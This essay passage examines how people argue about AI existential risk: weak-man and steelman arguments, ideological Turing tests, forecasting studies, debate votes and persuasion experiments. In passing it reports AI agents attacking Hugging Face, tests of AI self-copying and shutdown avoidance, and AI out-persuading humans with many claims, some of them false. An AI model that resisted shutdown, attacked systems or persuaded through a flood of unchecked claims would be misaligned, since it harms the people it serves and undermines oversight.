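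A sceptic sets up a hollow man by saying, "Some people think ChatGPT will wake up one morning and launch the missiles," and a doomer does the same by saying, "Some people think nothing can go wrong because computers are logical." Both examples are invented, but so many people argue about AI that somebody has probably said each one sincerely. A critic who quoted that person would be attacking a weak man instead.

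### What goes wrong in a weak man

A weak man argument can be accurate in everything except its conclusion. Aikin and Casey imagine someone who favours buying local food because it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, doesn't travel across the country, and supports nearby farms. A critic answers that the fuel saved on transport is tiny and calls the whole movement ludicrous. The critic may be right about the fuel but hasn't addressed the benefit to nearby farms.

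Hanania's list lets us calculate how little a refutation of this kind achieves. If a doomer proved that reason and morality don't go together, the probability that AI will be benevolent would fall from 10% to zero, and Hanania's chance of doom would rise from 12% to 13%. Refuting the idea that research will stagnate would instead raise it to 19%, and in either case the sceptics would still have seven objections.

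A reader commenting on the blog post *The weak man* pointed out that a critic who rejects a claim after refuting one argument for it is relying on an unstated assumption that nobody has offered any other reason to believe it. Few critics would say this aloud, because it's usually false, but the trick works on people who don't know the better arguments.

Newcomers therefore find weak men hard to spot. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, write that one can detect a misrepresentation only by knowing the correct picture. Someone who has read Grace will notice that a columnist has refuted the coffee comparison and ignored her. A newcomer will see that the columnist has soundly refuted an argument that a famous scientist really made, and may reasonably think the sceptics have lost.

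Refuting a weak argument can still be useful, because many people may believe it and dealing with it first can leave room for a better discussion. Aikin and Casey think the mistake is using the refutation to end the discussion early, or to suggest that the other side isn't competent enough to take part. A critic can avoid both by adding that the argument is popular and that there are better ones.

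It's also fair to attack only the weakest premise of an argument that needs all its premises to be true. Carlsmith's argument has six, so a critic can focus on the one that looks least likely. But the critic then has to answer the best argument for that premise, because refuting a poor argument for it would be a weak man on a smaller scale.

### Why people defend the worst members of their own side

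Alexander's essay *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) begins with an argument on Tumblr. A user he calls Alice said she hated people who frivolously diagnose themselves with autism without knowing anything about it. Beth, who had diagnosed herself after careful research, objected that this was hurtful. Alexander wondered why Beth hadn't agreed, since Alice's description didn't fit her.

Alexander answers that Beth expected other people to judge careful and careless self-diagnosers together. He thinks attacks on a group's worst members can hurt everyone in it, partly because people think in terms of typical examples. Someone whose idea of religion comes from the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets funerals, will see religion differently from someone who thinks of the church down the road. He also describes an "inoculation effect", in which people who have seen a terrible argument for an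 idea defeated are more likely to doubt the idea later, even when they hear a much better argument.

This can happen even if each attack is reasonable. Alexander imagines a Jewish man in tsarist Russia who hears about a Jewish murderer one day and greedy Jewish bankers the next. None of these remarks are about him, and some are true. But when he and a Christian neighbour dispute a loan, the neighbour tells him to give up, because everyone would side with a Christian against a Jew. The "superweapon" is this build-up of remarks, and fear of it gives people a reason to defend members of their own group whom they dislike.

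Otherwise, Alexander thinks, they will have to start every speech by explaining that they aren't like those people. Narayanan and Kapoor have already had to give similar explanations. Their original essay said that "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact", a line the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quoted when it recommended their work. Months later, in their guide, they were still explaining that they hadn't meant "nothing to see here" and asking readers not to mistake them for AI sceptics. But they think the word "normal" caused some of the confusion, so other sceptics' bad arguments may not be to blame.

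Alexander's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and people don't always defend their own side. For example, the sceptic who writes The Deep Dish said publicly that his fellow sceptics' arguments embarrassed him. He may have felt safe saying so because he was about to offer arguments he thought were better.

Alexander also considers people who have a real grievance against a group's worst members. If Westboro's members throw bricks through an atheist's window, the atheist should be able to complain without being told that most religious people are nicer. Likewise, if someone who feared AI doom threatened an engineer, she could object without reading Carlsmith first. She would be objecting to the threat, which even the best argument for doom can't excuse.

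### Should critics improve their opponents' arguments?

A steelman is the best version of an opposing argument that one can build, whether or not anyone holds it. For example, someone could turn Schmidt's remark that people would notice a hostile AI into an argument about how slowly hospitals and courts adopt new technology.

The blog post *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024) defends steelmanning, or repairing an opponent's argument before answering it, as something that anyone who wants the truth will naturally do. It quotes Steven Kaas, who wrote in 2008 that "if you're interested in producing truth, you will fix your opponents' arguments for them". Suppose someone criticises your idea and gets a detail wrong. If you refute the criticism as it stands, you learn nothing, but if you repair it first, you may discover a real weakness in your idea. The post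 compares this to programming, where people often accept a colleague's suggestion with changes of their own.

Steelmanning matters most when one side has put less work into its own case. If many doubters thought about AI doom for a weekend and moved on, as Sempere suspects, some of them may have noticed real flaws but described them badly. A doomer who refutes only their written arguments will miss those flaws.

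But making an argument stronger can also mislead people. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, call this "iron manning" and argue that it is sometimes a fallacy. Their earlier paper gives the example of the Republican politician Eric Cantor, who wrongly denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan had cut taxes by more than he raised them. Cantor hadn't made this better claim, and crediting him with it made the interviewer look as if she had got her facts wrong.

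Something similar could happen to Swoboda and colleagues, who criticised the idea that people could simply switch off a superintelligence. If a defender of Schmidt says he really meant that institutions would be slow to trust AI, their criticism will look like an attack on a straw man, even though it answered what he said.

Aikin and Casey suggest that improving someone's argument is a mistake in any of these situations:

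1. The improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful.
2. Improving and answering it would take more time than people have, and they have clearer issues to discuss.
3. Taking this speaker seriously would encourage more bad arguments.
4. The improvement would make earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

Steelmanning is safer in private than in a public debate, because someone thinking alone doesn't risk encouraging the speaker or embarrassing the critics.

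In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger complains that steelmanning gets in the way of understanding people. He argues that what someone believes is a factual question, and that we get it wrong if we replace their belief with one we find more sensible. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who says steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resemble his actual views. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who thinks an outsider's supposed improvement is usually worse than the original and so ends up as a weak man.

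A friendly reader who tries to strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's case can misrepresent it. Interest in their essay rose after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, disappointed many people. Such a reader might then have added that AI progress was slowing down. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities improve fast, so they wrote that a disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view. The addition would also have tied their argument to a prediction that later models have undermined.

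One commenter on the post that defends steelmanning suggested applying it to positions rather than people. This keeps most of the benefit, since a doomer can still offer a better argument for Schmidt's conclusion without claiming that Schmidt made it.

### Stating a view as its holders would

Bensinger would usually rather see people try to pass each other's Ideological Turing Test. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed this test on Econlib (2011) after fellow economist Paul Krugman claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan defined passing as stating opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". The name comes from the Turing Test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human.

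Caplan, a libertarian, offered to bet that he could pass as a liberal better than Krugman could pass as a libertarian. Caplan would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would face the same test among five libertarians, and whoever fooled more voters would win. If the voters were guessing, about one in six would pick the impostor.

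An AI version of Caplan's ideological Turing test could put Hanania in a room with five doomers and Soares in a room with five sceptics. Caplan warned that a fair comparison has to match intellectuals with intellectuals and test people on their own field. Otherwise the doomers could win by sending a researcher to compete with a talk-show host.

Researchers have tried simpler versions of the test on other topics. Econlib describes a 1972 study of students who were "hawks" or "doves" about the Vietnam War. The students wrote statements that they thought a typical hawk and a typical dove would endorse. A second group of hawks then rejected more of the hawk statements written by doves than of those written by hawks, and doves showed the same pattern with the dove statements.

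In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) report the more encouraging result that people on opposite sides of three British controversies (Brexit, veganism and Covid-19 vaccines) understood each other well. They recruited 1,200 people and asked half of them to write three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. To pass, a participant had to write reasons for the opposing view that its real supporters agreed with at least as much as they agreed with each other's. People who passed were less likely to rate their opponents as ignorant, immoral or irrational.

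This doesn't show that learning to pass makes people more generous, since it may be easier to understand opponents you already respect. Giving a reason for being vegan is also much easier than reconstructing Carlsmith's six premises.

Tests like these also reward people for stating the typical view, which may not be the best one. If most sceptics believed that we could always switch AI off, an impostor would do best to say so, and might get caught by reciting Grace's counterarguments instead. A doomer could therefore pass without hearing the strongest argument against doom. Someone with a good memory might also pass by repeating answers they didn't understand.

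Brand and colleagues mention a rule from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that partly avoids this problem. He said critics should restate a position so well that its holder replies, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." This rule lets critics improve the argument, but its holder can reject their changes.

The post defending steelmanning objects that passing such tests takes too long to be a normal part of an argument. Its author admits to being unable to pass as a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, doesn't have time to learn, and doesn't want critics to have to pass a test before pointing out a mistake. The objection is reasonable when the question is whether a claim is true, because someone who misunderstands most of what Carlsmith believes can still find an error in one of his premises.

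### When the typical argument matters

A patient choosing a hospital should care more about its usual results than about its best operation, because she will get whichever surgeon is on duty. Similarly, someone who can't judge the arguments about AI herself, and lowers her p(doom) because many researchers aren't worried, is relying on the ordinary researcher's reasoning. Most of the experts in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, which should make her trust their lack of worry less, however good Grace's essay is. If she were deferring to Grace alone, she should look at Grace's reasoning and ignore the survey.

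Typical arguments are also a better guide to what a movement will do with power. Hanania fears that campaigners against doom will bring in government control and delay AI indefinitely. To find out whether they would, he would do better to ask what the likely regulators believe and which compromises their supporters would accept. He can't learn this from Carlsmith's premises, because Carlsmith probably won't be writing the laws. Doomers should judge the campaign against AI regulation the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor may make the best case against doom, but the campaign's donors and candidates will have more say over what it does.

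The arguments that matter here are the ones that influential people typically make. If a movement has ten thousand members and twelve of them draft its bills, a survey of all ten thousand could be quite misleading about the arguments behind those bills.

Anyone who wants to correct public beliefs has to answer the arguments the public accepts. Most people who dismissed the risk in the British poll said that something else would destroy civilisation first. A lecturer who refuted only Grace would not address that belief. He should discuss it even though no serious sceptics rely on it, as long as he doesn't claim to have refuted their case by doing so.

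In all these cases, the typical argument is evidence about how people reason, what they will do or what they have misunderstood. It can be useful for this without being the best evidence about what AI will do.

### A poor argument for a good bill

Suppose a legislator is considering a bill that would require AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. A witness tells her the bill is urgent because chatbots are already conscious and are hiding it. His argument is poor, but the bill is still defensible. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face didn't know at first whose agents they were, and a reporting rule might have helped it find out sooner.

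How much a witness's poor argument for a bill should count against it depends on who the witness is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there's a 60% chance the bill would do more good than harm. An ordinary campaigner might give a poor argument 90% of the time if the bill is good and 95% of the time if it's bad, so hearing one should lower her estimate only to 59%. But a witness who drafted the bill and had an hour to defend it might give a poor argument 20% of the time if the bill is good and 60% of the time if it's bad, so her estimate should fall to 33%. She can learn more by asking the witness whether this is the best reason he knows.

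She can also check whether people who don't share his beliefs support the bill. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about how likely people are to lose control of AI, but both groups support mandatory incident reporting. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that common ground on policy matters more than agreement about beliefs. Reports could be worth having to manage ordinary accidents or to give early warning of something worse, and the case for the bill needs only one of these reasons to hold. Both could hold even if no chatbot is conscious.

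The legislator should still read the bill with the witness's argument in mind. If the people who drafted it were mostly worried about conscious chatbots, they may have defined an "incident" as a sign of consciousness and left out break-ins. The officials who enforce the law may share his theory and spend their budget on it. And if her colleagues vote for the bill because he persuaded them, they could stop supporting it when somebody refutes him. She might therefore amend the bill, give better reasons for it in her own speech, or vote for it and not invite him to testify again.

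### What can a reader do in an hour?

Nobody has time to find the best argument for every view, so most people are right to ignore most views after a quick look. But ignoring a view is different from deciding that its supporters have no good arguments. Someone who reads one bad objection to AI doom can stop there, but she has learned only that one objection is bad.

If she does have an hour, she should choose what to read instead of relying on what people share. Suppose one in 37 of the objections in her social media feed is careful, as in the earlier invented example. If she reads thirty picked at random, she has only a 56% chance of finding even one careful objection.

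It's quicker to ask a few well-informed doomers which objection they find hardest to answer. Asking which objections they answer most often would work less well, because people tend to choose objections that are easy to answer.

If she has no doomer to ask, she could spend the first twenty minutes on Grace, who sets out the basic case for doom before describing its gaps, and the next twenty on Narayanan and Kapoor. Their original essay is long, but their guide gives the main idea in a paragraph. The guide also explains that they think people could still influence the outcome if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system.

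Someone who turns to Narayanan and Kapoor for the case against AI doom should read their argument about safety. Readers have particularly liked their argument that AI will change the economy slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that someone can accept that argument and still reject the one about safety. Their more important claim for AI doom is that people can control AI without aligning it, and they say that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

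That leaves fifteen minutes for the AI Futures Project's reply on this point, including its comparison between a hostile superintelligence and Mossad. She can spend the last five writing down which step on each side she found least convincing, so that she knows where to start if she ever gets another hour.

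## Does hearing the other side's best case settle the disagreement?

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict things, paid 22 people to argue about AI doom for eight weeks. Their views were almost as far apart at the end as at the start.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. Eleven of the participants were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. In an earlier FRI tournament, each had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and other people who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%.

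The organisers asked the skeptics to read a series of essays on AI risk, and most skeptics also questioned specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

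| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's forecast was 250 times as high as the skeptics' at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end.

Even this small convergence may have had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another had moved some probability to futures in which AI takes over without causing what FRI counted as a catastrophe.

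FRI's narrow definition covered only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It excluded other kinds of doom, such as AI ruling over billions of people forever, so a participant's p(doom) could be higher than their forecast. The forecasts are also from 2023, and the participants' views may have changed a lot since then.

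### Why did they still disagree?

The disagreement doesn't seem to come from the two groups misunderstanding each other. When FRI asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, each group's account of the other's case closely matched what the other group wrote, so they would probably have done well on an Ideological Turing Test. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

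The groups might also have expected different things to happen soon. To test this, they came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average.

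Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who gives doom a 0.1% chance can't also think there's more than a 10% chance of evidence that will raise it above 1%, because then their forecast should already be higher. The groups might also interpret the same event differently. If they were told only that an AI had resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might imagine it defying a government, while a skeptic might imagine something harmless that technically fit the description. The attack on Hugging Face would be a good test of this, but FRI doesn't seem to have asked the same 22 people about it.

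The skeptics and the concerned participants agreed about more than their forecasts suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in nearly all economically important work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included disasters such as half the population dying or most people becoming miserable, the skeptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median skeptic didn't expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045.

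Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to beliefs that go beyond AI. The skeptics, like Cowen's "base-raters" at the start of the COVID pandemic, tended to assume that the world changes slowly. They also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that cleverer species have often wiped out less clever ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. The participants had held these different priors for much longer than the eight weeks of the study.

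Still, the project may understate how much arguments can change people's minds. FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, and the skeptics had already stayed unworried through a tournament that rewarded persuasive arguments. People with less settled views might have changed them more.

The disagreement may also matter less than it appears. One participant thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high".

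### Has either side been better at forecasting?

If one group had a much better forecasting record, the rest of us could defer to it without judging the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts on 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Not all of these questions were about AI, and the results can't show who is right about 2100.

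On at least one question about AI, both groups expected progress to be slower than it was. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The experts, who were also the more worried group, came closer, which is slightly in their favour.

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI, though. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of hacking, the forecasters were 20 points too low.

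### What can an audience vote show?

Public debates try to measure persuasion more quickly. On 22 June 2023, four AI experts debated whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out concert hall in Toronto, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, argued that it does, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

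Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. According to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the voting system broke down, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. They first reported that support had fallen to 61%, then corrected this to 64%. Von Wendt, who is worried about AI, had expected Tegmark and Bengio to win easily.

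LeCun and Mitchell therefore won under the rules of the debate, which reward the side that gains votes. But the final vote was taken by email, which makes even that win doubtful. If nobody had changed their mind, but 50% of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents had answered the email, the final vote would still have been 64% to 36%.

Munk Debates (2023) also reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. We can't work out this figure from the vote totals, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. If everyone voted both times, the share who switched could have been anything from 3% to 69%.

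The motion didn't mention doom either. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably have voted that AI poses an existential threat. So we can't infer from the result how many people in the hall thought doom was likely, let alone whether it is.

Von Wendt's post and one comment on it may be more informative than the vote. Von Wendt thought Bengio and Tegmark had by far the stronger arguments, but that newcomers could more easily follow their opponents' claims, such as that people have always feared new technology. The commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but the debate moved him towards Bengio, because he had already heard and accepted everything the other side said. Even an honest listener can find an argument good without being moved by it, since an argument he has already taken into account shouldn't move him again.

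### Who moves, and how far?

A survey at Harvard in March 2026 fits this explanation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the responses of people who came to hear Soares talk about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent much longer answering questions, including counterarguments that Kestin had collected. Before and after the event, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

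Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

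The experts' result depends on two people, so it's very weak evidence. The rest of the pattern may have arisen because newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, or because they were less able to spot flaws in them, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Everyone had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, half the audience didn't complete both surveys, and the speaker was one of the two researchers.

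The research group AI Impacts tried to compare individual arguments. In August 2024 it published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The following month, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reported the results of showing those arguments to Americans. Each participant gave a p(doom), read one argument and then gave a p(doom) again. Some participants read a control argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

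In the main survey of 500 people, 20% raised their p(doom), 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3%. The argument from expert opinion did worst, though worried people use it constantly. A reader suggested that the experts may have seemed reassuring. The argument mentioned that they give extinction a chance of about 5%, while the average participant had started at 24%.

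The music argument ranked third from the bottom at raising p(doom) but third from the top for how compelling people found it. So people can call an argument compelling even when it gives them no reason to expect doom. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their p(doom) from 26% to zero.

Including objections changed people's views more than the choice of argument did. In a first survey of about 40 people, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their p(doom) while 7 raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, people moved slightly upwards overall. This was a small, informal survey that its organisers hadn't checked carefully. But if the result holds up, whether an argument for doom makes readers more or less worried could depend on whether it is printed with objections.

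### Do arguments or events change people's minds?

People who have changed their minds about doom sometimes explain why, and their reasons are often different from the ones their opponents were offering.

In April 2023 the blogger Sarah Constantin published "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", which relied mostly on her view that machine learning wasn't on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. She later withdrew this argument in *Rethinking AI*. She had assumed that nobody would pay for AI-trained robots, but investors then gave one robotics company $675 million. She had also thought that serious engineers didn't aim for AGI, but then Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, co-founded a company to build it. She concluded that she had underestimated how hard people will work on a difficult technology if there is enough money in it.

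This made her think the industry would eventually build real minds, but it didn't make her a doomer. She still doubts that an AI could master the physical world without experiments, and she says she doesn't know what would happen after someone built AGI. She gave up an objection to the first step in the case for doom and left the other steps open.

The programmer Fernando Borretti has moved further, from excitement about AI to extreme concern, as he explains in *The Education of a Doomer* (2026). He had hoped alignment would be an ordinary engineering problem, but he thinks newer training methods have made AI systems harder to understand and more misaligned. He had also assumed people would want to stay in control, but he lost confidence in this as he watched them let AI write their papers, code and even their side of online arguments. He calls the change a "slow, gradual accumulation of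 tiny little grains of evidence".

Borretti's examples are evidence that people readily hand tasks to AI. They are weaker evidence that people will permanently hand over power, because someone who lets a chatbot write an essay can still write the next one herself. His economic fears seem to be based less on events. He reasoned for himself that a state has little incentive to support people who have neither economic nor political power.

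The sceptic who writes The Deep Dish had already moved away from believing in AI doom, then moved slightly back towards it. In *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, he answers some of the hundreds of people who responded to his essay. One had asked how we would deal with the AI equivalent of a serial killer who thought vastly faster than us. He then discussed this on a podcast with two other sceptics. One said that a fast mind would still have to wait for slow physical experiments, and that a person with a computer already has most of its advantages. The other replied that people still do most of their creative thinking at human speed.

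He sided with the second. He decided that an AGI that had read every book could do a great deal of useful thinking before it needed an experiment. He ended up "slightly closer to the doomer camp", though more confident in some of his other claims. The argument clearly changed his mind, and it came partly from a person on his own side.

We can't learn from three essays how people usually change their minds, since those who drift from one view to another without noticing don't write about it. Writers may also be wrong about what changed their minds. But in Constantin's and Borretti's accounts, events caused much of the change, as they did for the concerned participants who cited new policies. People still had to interpret those events. Constantin could have decided that investors in robots were foolish, but she didn't because her view of markets had changed.

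### Persuasive and sound

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and persuasive if it changes people's minds. Someone who can't check the premises may have nothing to judge the argument by except the feeling of being persuaded.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first posted in 2013, Scott Alexander describes the danger of relying on the other side's best case to settle a disagreement. He found Immanuel Velikovsky's drastic rewriting of ancient history convincing, then found Velikovsky's critics just as convincing, until he read the replies to the critics. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, so he should ignore how convincing they seemed and stick with his prior, which in practice meant trusting mainstream historians.

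"Learned helplessness" is a term from psychology for giving up after repeated failures, but Alexander thinks that giving up in this way is often wise. Suppose a reader would be convinced by 80% of skilled arguments for true claims and 80% of those for false ones. Her being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a p(doom) of 20% should stay at 20%. If she would be convinced by only 60% of the arguments for false claims, it should rise to 25%. (The best argument out of many attempts deserves even less trust.)

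This advice is harder to follow for AI than for ancient history, because there is no mainstream view to adopt. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Someone who ignored every argument and adopted the median would not expect doom, but would still give it a 1 in 20 chance.

The problem is getting worse because AI can now produce persuasive arguments faster than people can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, then rated it again after a text conversation with a person or an AI arguing for it. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

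The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI moved people another 4.6 points. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

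The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, review their earlier conversations and see what it would have said in their place.

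Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no correlation with whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up.

Nobody in these experiments argued about AI doom, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. But the results are a reason for caution about any long list of arguments, whether from a doomer or a sceptic, because adding claims can make a case more persuasive even if the added claims are wrong.

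Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

A reader can run a rough version of Alexander's test on herself. She could ask an AI to make the best case that doom is likely, write down her p(doom), and a week later ask it to make the best case that doom is unlikely. If both cases convince her, her feeling of conviction is weak evidence on this subject, and she should go back to the estimate she started with unless she has checked some of the claims herself.
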